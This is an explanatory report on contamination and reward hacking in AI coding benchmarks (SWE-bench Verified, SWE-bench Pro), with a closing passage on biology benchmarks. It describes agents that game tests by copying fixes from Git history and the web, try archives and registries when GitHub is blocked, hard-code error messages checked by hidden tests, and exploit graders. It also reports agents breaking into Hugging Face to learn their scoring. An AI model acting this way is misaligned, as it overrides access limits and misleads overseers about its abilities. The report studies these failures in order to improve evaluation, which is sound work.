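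Tests written alongside one solution can fail other valid solutions. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a setting that the software ignores. To pass the test, the model must produce a warning message with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion it cannot see. To remove items like this, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 items. Three people judged each item, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of the items, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

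OpenAI wanted a better set because SWE-bench was one of several evaluations it used under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level in the framework's Model Autonomy risk category. In 2024 the company worried mainly that faulty tests made models look weaker than they were, but it also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the benchmark's tasks.

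Even without contamination, a high score on SWE-bench Verified would be weak evidence that a model can complete a long project, because most of the problems are short. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer could fix 196 of the 500 in under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

### OpenAI's search for remembered fixes

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before 23 February, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or retired 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks.

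OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1, the version then under development.

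GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, as a human Django programmer might. That differs from remembering a gold patch, but in both cases the model has information that was supposed to be left out of the item, and it is scored as if it had worked the answer out.

To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in the set. GPT-5 received the item's identification number, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out any information the other model had about the item. It could change the instructions, rephrase the question, supply the first words of the reply, and adjust its approach based on earlier answers.

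After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the item the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answers and its questions might have revealed them, so another judge checked the cases rated "strong" for excessive hints. OpenAI's researchers then manually reviewed the examples they published.

One item concerned a Django rule for usernames that wrongly allowed a name to end in a line break. GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the task description and the patch, giving only the item's number, 11099. Gemini named the right file and reproduced both changed lines with the correct line numbers. The prompt did not describe the bug, and nobody could work it out from the number. This matters because the patch only replaces one symbol in two places, so an expert who knew about the bug could easily have written the same thing.

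The example from GPT-5.2 is less convincing. GPT-5 had given it a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 produced two new lines of code, which OpenAI describes as the exact gold patch. The lines match, and they include a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. But GPT-5.2 put them before the code that looks for the username under another name, and the gold patch puts them after it. GPT-5.2's version would block logins on sites that identify users by, for example, an email address. The model seems to have memorized the lines but not their position.

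These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the items or their solutions. We can't tell from them how many items each model had seen, because OpenAI published no count of the strong cases. We also can't tell how many points exposure added to any score, since a model may have memorized fixes for bugs it could have fixed anyway. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, because their training included details that the tests require and the issue omits. It illustrates this with cases like `edit_only` but gives no figure for the size of the effect.

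Like the masking experiment on MMLU, the probe lacks a comparison with unseen items. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark, so only the excess over the rate for outside files suggests exposure.

*Cross-Context Verification* also cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue's text or comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches on SWE-bench. A model can copy the solution without remembering anything, so questioning it about its training data would not reveal the problem.

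### Flawed tests and scores above 84%

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that many of the remaining tests were faulty. It audited 138 items that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious problems with the tests or description in 59.4% of the items.

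Tests that were too narrow affected 35.5% of the audited items. One such test, for the code-checking tool pylint, requires a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for things the issue did not request. One item from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

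The 59.4% rate corresponds to about 82 of the 138 items, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. If those items were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and any score well above that would need an explanation.

The flawed items are useful for detecting recall, although OpenAI did not plan them for that purpose. In the inflation formula, S = p + e·r·(1 − p), the true ability p is zero on an impossible item, so the expected score is e·r, the chance that the model has seen the answer and remembers it.

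Scores have since risen well above 84%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 93.9%, averaged over five trials, or about 470 items. Only 418 items are outside the flawed group, so the model must have solved at least 51 or 52 of the 82 flawed ones, or roughly 63%.

Memory could explain this, but the items may also have been easier to solve than they looked. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", so a better model might solve some of them. It chose items that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. The name `get_annotation` is a natural choice for a function that gets annotations, and OpenAI accepts that some models might guess it. A thorough model might also notice and fix the two SymPy faults that the issue doesn't mention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress,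 considered the benchmark's error rate relatively low in an earlier review.

Better harnesses, the software around a model, have also raised scores. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that upgrading its tools, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved results significantly. In 2024, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench varied from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. A better harness helps a model search the project and check its work, but it can't supply a function name that appears nowhere in the issue or the code. Better harnesses therefore explain progress on the sound items better than they explain success on the flawed ones.

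The count of 82 could also be too low, because OpenAI audited only the items that o3 had trouble with. If o3 had memorised the answer to a flawed item and solved it every time, the item would not have been in the audit.

To measure the role of memory, Anthropic used automatic detectors to estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory, then removed the suspicious items and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the items in each SWE-bench version it tested. That setting was meant to catch most memorized solutions, so it probably also removed many items that the model had solved without help from memory. Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the original lead was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained.

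Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and added that Mythos Preview had also improved on internal tests that were in no training data. But it acknowledged a sign of memorisation. As it put the suspicious items back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder items that the older models couldn't solve.

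Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and comparing two models can't show how much memory contributed to either score, because Opus 4.6 may have memorised items too. Still, the analysis makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the difference between the two scores. A score near 94% probably includes some help from memory or knowledge of later software versions. The 84% line is better treated as the point where such help becomes hard to rule out than as the highest score an uncontaminated model could reach.

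### Disguising the code

Researchers can also test for recall by changing what the model sees without changing the bug. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a system called SchrodingerRepo that disguises a project in four ways:

- It rewords the issue while keeping all the information needed to fix the bug.
- It renames the project's files, functions and other parts. For instance, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` throughout.
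- It changes the order of functions and classes within a file.
- It rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

With renaming, the model sees and uses the new names, and a translator converts its commands back to the original names before they run. For the reordered and rewritten code, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that the changes broke nothing and left the bug in place. Reviewers also inspected 100 random items for each type of change. The results are averages over three differently disguised versions of each item.

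| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Loss in points | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 92% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 75% |

All four models scored lower, but each kept at least three-quarters of its original score. Gemini's 14.4-point loss is not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage. If Gemini lost nothing on the other 200, its loss over the whole set would be 8.6 points.

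Most of the drop came from renaming, which on its own lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full set by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Reordering or rewriting the code lowered them by at most 3.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points. Rewording alone, the method Reddy M and Karmakar used on MMLU, would therefore have shown almost no effect here.

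GPT-5.4-mini also took 76% more actions per item on the disguised code, and DeepSeek took 116% more. Between 81.6% and 83.6% of the extra actions went into exploring the project, for example by searching for and reading files, and few went into editing or testing. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch. This suggests that what the models had memorized included where things are in these projects.

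The inflation formula gives a rough estimate of the recall these losses would imply. If the disguise removed all recall and did no other harm, the disguised score would equal p, and e·r would be (S − p)/(1 − p). This gives 0.13 for GPT-5.1, 0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.18 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's smaller loss is therefore compatible with as much exposure as GPT-5.4-mini, since a stronger model solves more tasks without recall. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the smaller loss to DeepSeek exploring more and so finding what it needs under the new names.

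### Checking that the disguise was fair

A disguised project could be harder to work on for reasons unrelated to memory. A reader can infer from the name `QuerySet` that the object is a set of database queries, but `LedgerSuite` is misleading, so a human programmer who had never heard of Django might also do worse with it. If that fully explained the drop, the drop would not be evidence about training data.

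To check whether the disguise made bugs harder in general, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 items created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, whose fixes the model could not have seen. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. It took only 8% more actions on the disguised versions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. Because the disguise did not lower the score on the new items, the researchers attribute the loss on SWE-bench Verified to familiarity.

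The control is small, though, and covers only one of the four models. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss on the new items would have been four or five of its 19 successes, which chance could hide. The new items were also much harder for the model, so the few it solved may have been simple enough that names hardly mattered. The much smaller rise in the number of actions is more persuasive, because it does not depend on those 19 successes.

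Renaming Django also keeps a model from using what it learned about Django from tutorials and manuals, which is useful in real work on the project. Chen and colleagues also disguised three projects outside SWE-bench and asked questions about their code. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, while DeepSeek's barely changed. The drop on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably reflects the loss of some general knowledge of well-known projects as well as remembered fixes.

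The disguise may not prevent all recall, however, because a model could still recognise a bug from its logic and remember how the developers fixed it. In a separate experiment, human experts revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and compared the models' answers with the hidden solution. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the items and produced details of the patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model named only the right file or function, which is weak evidence of leakage because models can often do that for projects outside the benchmark.

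Models answer questions about a project better when they can read its code than when they rely on memory alone. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 528 questions about ten of SWE-bench's projects, first without the code and then with the code but no comments or documentation. Access to the code raised the average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain comes from the grading, because a third of the marks are for naming specific files and functions, which is easy with the code at hand.

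### Measuring copied code in larger projects

The SchrodingerRepo study tested models on small bug fixes and did not include the strongest models of 2026. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 leading models on building whole programs. In each of its 186 tasks, the model starts with a written specification and an empty folder, and has no internet access. The tasks are based on real GitHub projects, so a model could have seen the original code in training. However, engineers wrote the specifications and hidden tests from scratch, with help from a language model, and designed the tests to accept any program that behaves as specified.

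To find copied code, Ding and colleagues ran a text-overlap search with runs of 12 tokens. Their measure, 12-gram containment, is the share of runs in the model's code that also occur in the original project:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of runs in the generated code, R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code, and the bars denote the number of runs. If 600 of the 1,000 runs in a file also occur in the original project, containment is 60%.

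Three Claude models copied far more than the rest. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% containment on 30 of the 186 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24. Each exceeded 97% on at least one task, which is very hard to explain unless the model remembered the fix. Kimi K3 exceeded 50% on four tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on two, while the other eight models never reached 50%.

Yet copying had no clear connection with success. Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower on the high-overlap tasks than on the other tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. There were so few high-overlap tasks that chance alone could produce differences of nearly 20 points in either direction, so these results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none. Even if memory caused Opus 5's entire 9.6-point difference, it would add only about 1.3 points to its overall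 score, because the difference applies to just 25 of the tasks.

The connection may be weak partly because the measure gives the share of the model's code that appears in the original, not the share of the original that the model reproduced. The models generally wrote much shorter programs than the originals, so a model could copy nearly every line it wrote and still leave out features that the tests require, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the gold patch is often a few lines long, and a model that remembers all of it has the complete answer.

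Comparing models gives better evidence that high scores do not depend on copying. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, close to Fable 5 at 65.3% and Opus 5 at 67.7%, and its highest containment on any task was 14.35%. It also did better than Opus 4.8, which solved 51.9% despite having 24 high-overlap tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly reports that leading models' successful solutions on a benchmark of restructuring code and writing tests shared little text with the gold patches.

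Low containment does not rule out every kind of recall, because a model may remember how a project is organised or which algorithm it uses without copying the code.

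## Answers looked up during the test in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, is partly protected against models remembering fixes from their training data. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks that the data company Scale AI built from 41 software projects. The 731 public tasks come from 11 projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this requirement to keep the code out of commercial training data. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks private, as well as 276 from codebases it bought from startups.

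The gold patches are also longer, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, so a model would have to remember much more than the two-line Django fix that Gemini recited. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect, so that the tests don't reject valid solutions.

Licensed code is still on the web, though. The projects' developers fixed these bugs before the tasks existed, and an agent with internet access can read the fixes on GitHub during the test. This is runtime contamination, which doesn't require the model to remember the answer and can happen even if its training data predates the fix.

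### How the fix stays within reach

Programmers track changes to a project with Git, which stores each saved change as a commit. To set up a task, the benchmark's software resets the project's files to the commit just before the fix, but this doesn't delete later commits. Many of them remained in the public SWE-bench Pro images, which are packaged copies of the test environments, and an agent could display the fix with an ordinary Git command.

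In May 2026, Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that one of its models was searching the Git history for the fixes to SWE-bench Pro tasks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) recounts that the model, still in training, had jumped 20% on the benchmark over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the public ranking, above much larger models. The team was suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. Poolside was training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as passing tests, so the model would get the same reward whether it worked out a fix or found one.

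Deleting the later commits removed only one source of answers. Agents also tried to download the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, which distribute finished software in many versions. Not all of these attempts succeeded. Poolside then added an instruction to each task, prohibiting agents from using online solutions or code from elsewhere in the project's history. In early testing, this reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

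### Cursor's audit of 731 transcripts

Cursor sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports the company's 2026 attempt to measure how often agents look up fixes. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended.

The study used 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting, "Max". Another model, the auditor, read each task description and everything the agent had done. It did not see whether the solution had passed, so the result could not affect its classification. The auditor classed 63% of the successful runs as retrieving the fix rather than deriving it.

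In 57% of all runs, the agent found the finished change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history. A few cases were more blatant. One agent found a web page with the hidden tests and the gold patch, and another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

Sometimes the agent could tell from the test environment that the bug was old. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers nine programming languages, involved a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, so it started looking for the solution.

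Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness that removed the Git history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. The harness also blocked internet access, except to approved package registries that the agent might need to install software. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

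The change also affected comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.5 at its highest listed setting by 79.2% to 77.8% in the standard harness, but trailed it by 71.6% to 74.4% in the strict one.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's CursorBench as an example. But he reports that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, and that Cursor does not treat the model's standard score on that benchmark as reliable.

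According to a footnote, Cursor's copies of the test environments were out of date. The maintainers of SWE-bench had since removed later commits from their images, so a team using the new ones should see less copying from Git history. This has a limited effect on the overall result, because the auditor found web lookup about six times as often as copying from Git history. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, according to another footnote. Agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

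### Why 63% retrieved does not mean 63% inflated

If Opus 4.8 could solve none of the tasks whose fixes it looked up, closing off the lookup would have cut its score to about a third. In fact the score fell by 14.1 points. The two results together give an estimate of how many of those tasks the model could solve by itself:

- Successes with a retrieved fix: 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points
- Other successes: 87.1 − 54.9 = 32.2 points

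Suppose that in the strict harness the model again solved the tasks behind those 32.2 points and again failed the tasks it had failed before. The other 73.0 − 32.2 = 40.8 points of its strict score must then come from tasks for which it had previously retrieved the fix. It therefore solved 40.8/54.9, or about 74%, of those tasks without the lookup, so looking up the fix changed the result on only about a quarter of them.

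Results vary between runs, so the supposition won't hold exactly. In the least favourable case, the model solved every task outside the retrieved group in the rerun, including those it had failed the first time. Those tasks are worth 45.1 points, so the other 27.9 points came from the retrieved group, and the model solved 51% of that group. If the auditor classified the runs correctly and the strict harness worked, Opus 4.8 can solve at least half of the tasks for which it looked up the answer.

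Cursor's auditor will have made mistakes, but Jain gives no error rate for it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports one for a similar detector, tested on 53 hand-labelled transcripts. It caught 29 of the 38 runs that had copied from a source, a detection recall of 0.76, and its precision was 0.94. If Cursor's auditor had the same error rates, it would have missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. The true share of retrieved successes would be about 77%, and the model would have solved about 79% of those tasks without help. Missed cases therefore make lookup seem rarer than it is, but also make the model seem more dependent on it.

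The inflation formula, S = p + e·r·(1 − p), applies to lookup as well as memory if e·r is the chance that the model finds the answer. With p = 0.730 and e·r = 0.549, the formula predicts a score of 87.8%, close to the actual 87.1%. Because the formula assumes that finding the answer is unrelated to being able to solve the task, the match suggests that Opus 4.8 looked up fixes about as often for tasks it could solve as for tasks it couldn't, so it seems to have searched routinely and not only when it was stuck.

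The strict score of 73.0% could be too high or too low as a measure of unaided skill. It could be too high because Cursor left some package registries open, and Poolside saw agents try to get corrected code from registries. Blocking the web could also lower the score by keeping agents from reading documentation, which is a normal part of programming and would not give away the fix.

### Reruns by other teams

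*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, tested the Git route separately, with the internet turned off. The researchers ran 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the public SWE-bench Pro images and on copies without the later commits, running each model five times. For ten of the 13, the score rose or fell by little more than a point without those commits. The other three fell further, Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 53.7% to 50.0% and GPT-5.4 from 59.9% to 56.6%.

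They also counted how often a successful agent had opened the commit that contained the gold patch. The table compares this count with the fall in score. It also includes Cursor's result for Opus 4.8 and a result for Qwen3-Coder Next, an open model that Gupta and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | Score from tasks with a retrieved fix (points) | Fall after closing the route (points) | Fall as a share of the first figure |
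|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max (Jain) | 54.9 | 14.1 | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 (Gupta and colleagues) | 5.3 | 3.3 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next (Gupta and colleagues) | 18.1 | 14.4 | 79% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Gupta and colleagues) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Opus 4.6 (Gupta and colleagues) | 4.7 | 6.9 | 147% |

The last column varies so much that the retrieval count alone is not enough to calculate the inflation. Some of the variation comes from Gupta and colleagues' count, which misses agents that saw the fix another way, such as in a general listing of changes or a nearby commit. This could explain why Opus 4.6 lost more points than the count would allow. Each score also has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. But Qwen3-Coder Next seems to have depended on the lookup much more than Opus 4.8 did, as one would expect of a weaker model. Qwen3-Coder Next's developer published a score of 44.3%, which is close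 to the model's result on the cleaned images (43.4%) and far below its result on the public ones (57.8%).

The two studies disagree about Opus 4.6. Jain found that its score fell by less than one point when both the web and the Git history were closed, while Gupta and colleagues found a drop of nearly seven points from closing the history alone. Their harness, unlike Jain's, was designed to push models to make frequent use of tools, which may have led Opus 4.6 to look through the history more often. This can have a large effect on scores. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the Git history before editing, its score on the public images rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without that instruction, it scored 49.7% on the cleaned images.

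In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in SWE-bench Multilingual. The code that built its test environments had removed later commits only from Python projects. They compared eight models on the benchmark's 300 tasks before and after a full cleanup, and no model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model was run only once in each condition, so a loss of 2.0 points, or six tasks, could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to explain why none of the eight improved.

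Some evaluators now close these routes before they report a score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says it hides the Git history and blocks GitHub for its public dashboard, and warns that more powerful models may find other ways around these fixes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, mentions a similar change to the official SWE-bench Pro image. Published SWE-bench Pro scores can therefore come from quite different tests.

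A model may be able to reach leaked answers without using them. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine configurations from a public ranking of AI agents to see whether answers could leak through training data, retrieval during the test or the harness. They could not rate any of the 27 combinations of configuration and route as closed, and they confirmed incidents in four configurations. They explicitly do not claim that these leaks raised any scores, because showing that would take a rerun like Cursor's.

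### Broken tasks and OpenAI's retraction

SWE-bench Pro also has faulty tests, despite the extra requirements its writers added. VentureBeat describes an audit by Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran each of ten model configurations on them three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve stood to gain from this comparison, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

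OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) examined the whole public set and reported that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the set). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

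OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Pro that were too narrow or too wide, as it had in SWE-bench Verified. It also found task descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than six months after making it. It said the tests it tracks need to be valid because their results inform its deployment and safety decisions.

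OpenAI had an interest in discounting the benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 had a published score of 58.6%, against 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the extent of the later repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2 suggests that OpenAI did not exaggerate the problem. Its audit could even have missed faults, since people reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

Broken tasks make Cursor's results harder to interpret. Tests that check too little make a task easier, and this was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's agents and 9.4% according to its engineers. The remaining broken tasks are unfairly hard and make up 23% to 25% of all tasks, which happens to be close to Datacurve's rate for rejected correct solutions. If a model could not pass any of these tasks without inside knowledge, it could score at most about 76% by its own work.

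An agent that copies the gold patch can pass despite these faults. Opus 4.8's standard score of 87.1% is well above 76%, and its strict score of 73.0% is just below. Some of the 14.1-point difference may therefore come from tasks whose tests would reject a correct solution, in which case the strict score understates the model's skill at fixing bugs. The 76% line is only approximate because, as with SWE-bench Verified, a capable model can sometimes guess what a badly specified test expects, and neither audit shows how often this happens.

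### Exploiting the scoring software

Besides looking up fixes, agents can get a high score without producing any solution, by exploiting weaknesses in the software that runs and grades the test. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to do this and tried it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100% or close to it on six, about 98% on another and 73% on the last.

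This shows what the scoring software would let through, not how often ordinary models exploit it. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents tried to exploit the test environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs on a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks. The benchmark's designers had reviewed the tests for such weaknesses and added several layers of checks. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, so these attempts cannot have produced high scores.

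The behaviour can also extend beyond the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how they would be scored on their test.

### When looking up a fix is legitimate

Good programmers look for existing solutions before they write their own. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to call one case of this cheating. In a graphics task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent searched for similar problems and found a small published program that had inspired the task but was not identical to it. They consider connecting a new problem with solved ones a key skill in software engineering. They also point out that many tasks need the internet, so a test without it would be less like the work people want agents to do.

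Jain accepts that some tests should keep the web and the project's history accessible. He asks evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure, design the harness to measure it, and describe the set-up when they report a score.

Whether lookup invalidates a score depends on what someone uses the score to claim. The standard score of 87.1% is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.8 can fix known bugs in an old copy of a public project using whatever it can find, at least as far as web lookups are concerned. Companies need this kind of work, for example when they run an old version of a library and want to copy a fix from a newer one. Looking up later commits in the Git history is harder to defend, since a programmer at work can't consult changes that colleagues have not yet made.

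The strict score of 73.0% is the better guide to whether the model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before, because there will be no answer to find. It is also the better guide for developers who want to know whether a model could carry out new engineering work without supervision.

An agent that has internet access and no rule against using it may be doing the task as given when it looks up the fix. Poolside added its explicit prohibition partly so that it could fairly penalise a model that looked up the fix anyway. Breaking that rule is evidence about whether the model follows instructions, even on a task it could have solved by itself.

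## Virology test scores and novices in a laboratory

A coding benchmark can run a model's program to see whether it works, but most biology benchmarks only score answers to questions. Developers use those scores to judge whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with real cells and viruses. That judgment can be wrong even if the test questions were not in the model's training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk and has added safeguards to match. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that benchmarks are appealing for such decisions because they are the only evaluations whose results can easily be compared between companies and over time, and because sample questions usually show what a score refers to.

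Until early 2025, biology benchmarks could also help a company rule out danger, because models did worse on them than biologists. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) points out that models now beat the experts on most of these tests. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) A score above the experts' is much harder to interpret than one below.

### Answering WMDP without the questions

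WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark) came out in March 2024. It uses four-option multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could contribute to building weapons. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

An investigator can check whether the options reveal the answers by showing a model the options without the questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports this test on WMDP-Bio with Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B. All three models picked the correct option for 405 of the questions, or 31.81%.

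Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because a question counted only if Llama 3.3 also got it right, and that model's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP's release.

The options themselves must contain clues, because luck does not explain the result either. Three models guessing independently would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 questions. A shared habit, such as preferring the third option, could make them guess alike, but if it had nothing to do with the correct answers, they could all be right on at most a quarter of the questions, about 318.

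A model that exploited all 405 questions and guessed on the rest would be expected to score

0.318 + 0.682 × 0.25 = 0.49,

compared with 0.25 for guessing alone. This was a problem for *Deep Ignorance*, which tests whether developers can keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology by filtering its training data. A filtered model could still score well through the clues, so the paper also reports results on the remaining 868 questions.

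Choosing correctly from the options alone sometimes takes knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that success without the question does not by itself show that an item is flawed. The BenchMarker method also asks models to guess the missing question, and flags an item only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question.

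Some of the 405 WMDP questions probably fall into the recycling category, where the models used biology to work out what the question must have been. But requiring all three models to succeed would miss clues that only one or two used. The 32% is reasonable evidence that shortcuts are common in WMDP-Bio, but it is not a precise count of bad questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs the test, says it has 322 questions about methods with both legitimate and harmful uses. The test excludes openly hazardous material and general molecular biology methods.

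Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works. Clues in the wording also help less than in WMDP, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong.

This marking rule makes differences in knowledge look larger. If a person or model has probability s of judging each statement correctly, and the judgements are independent, the probability of getting all n statements in a question right is sⁿ. On six-statement questions, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly scores about 23%, while someone who judges 90% correctly scores about 53%.

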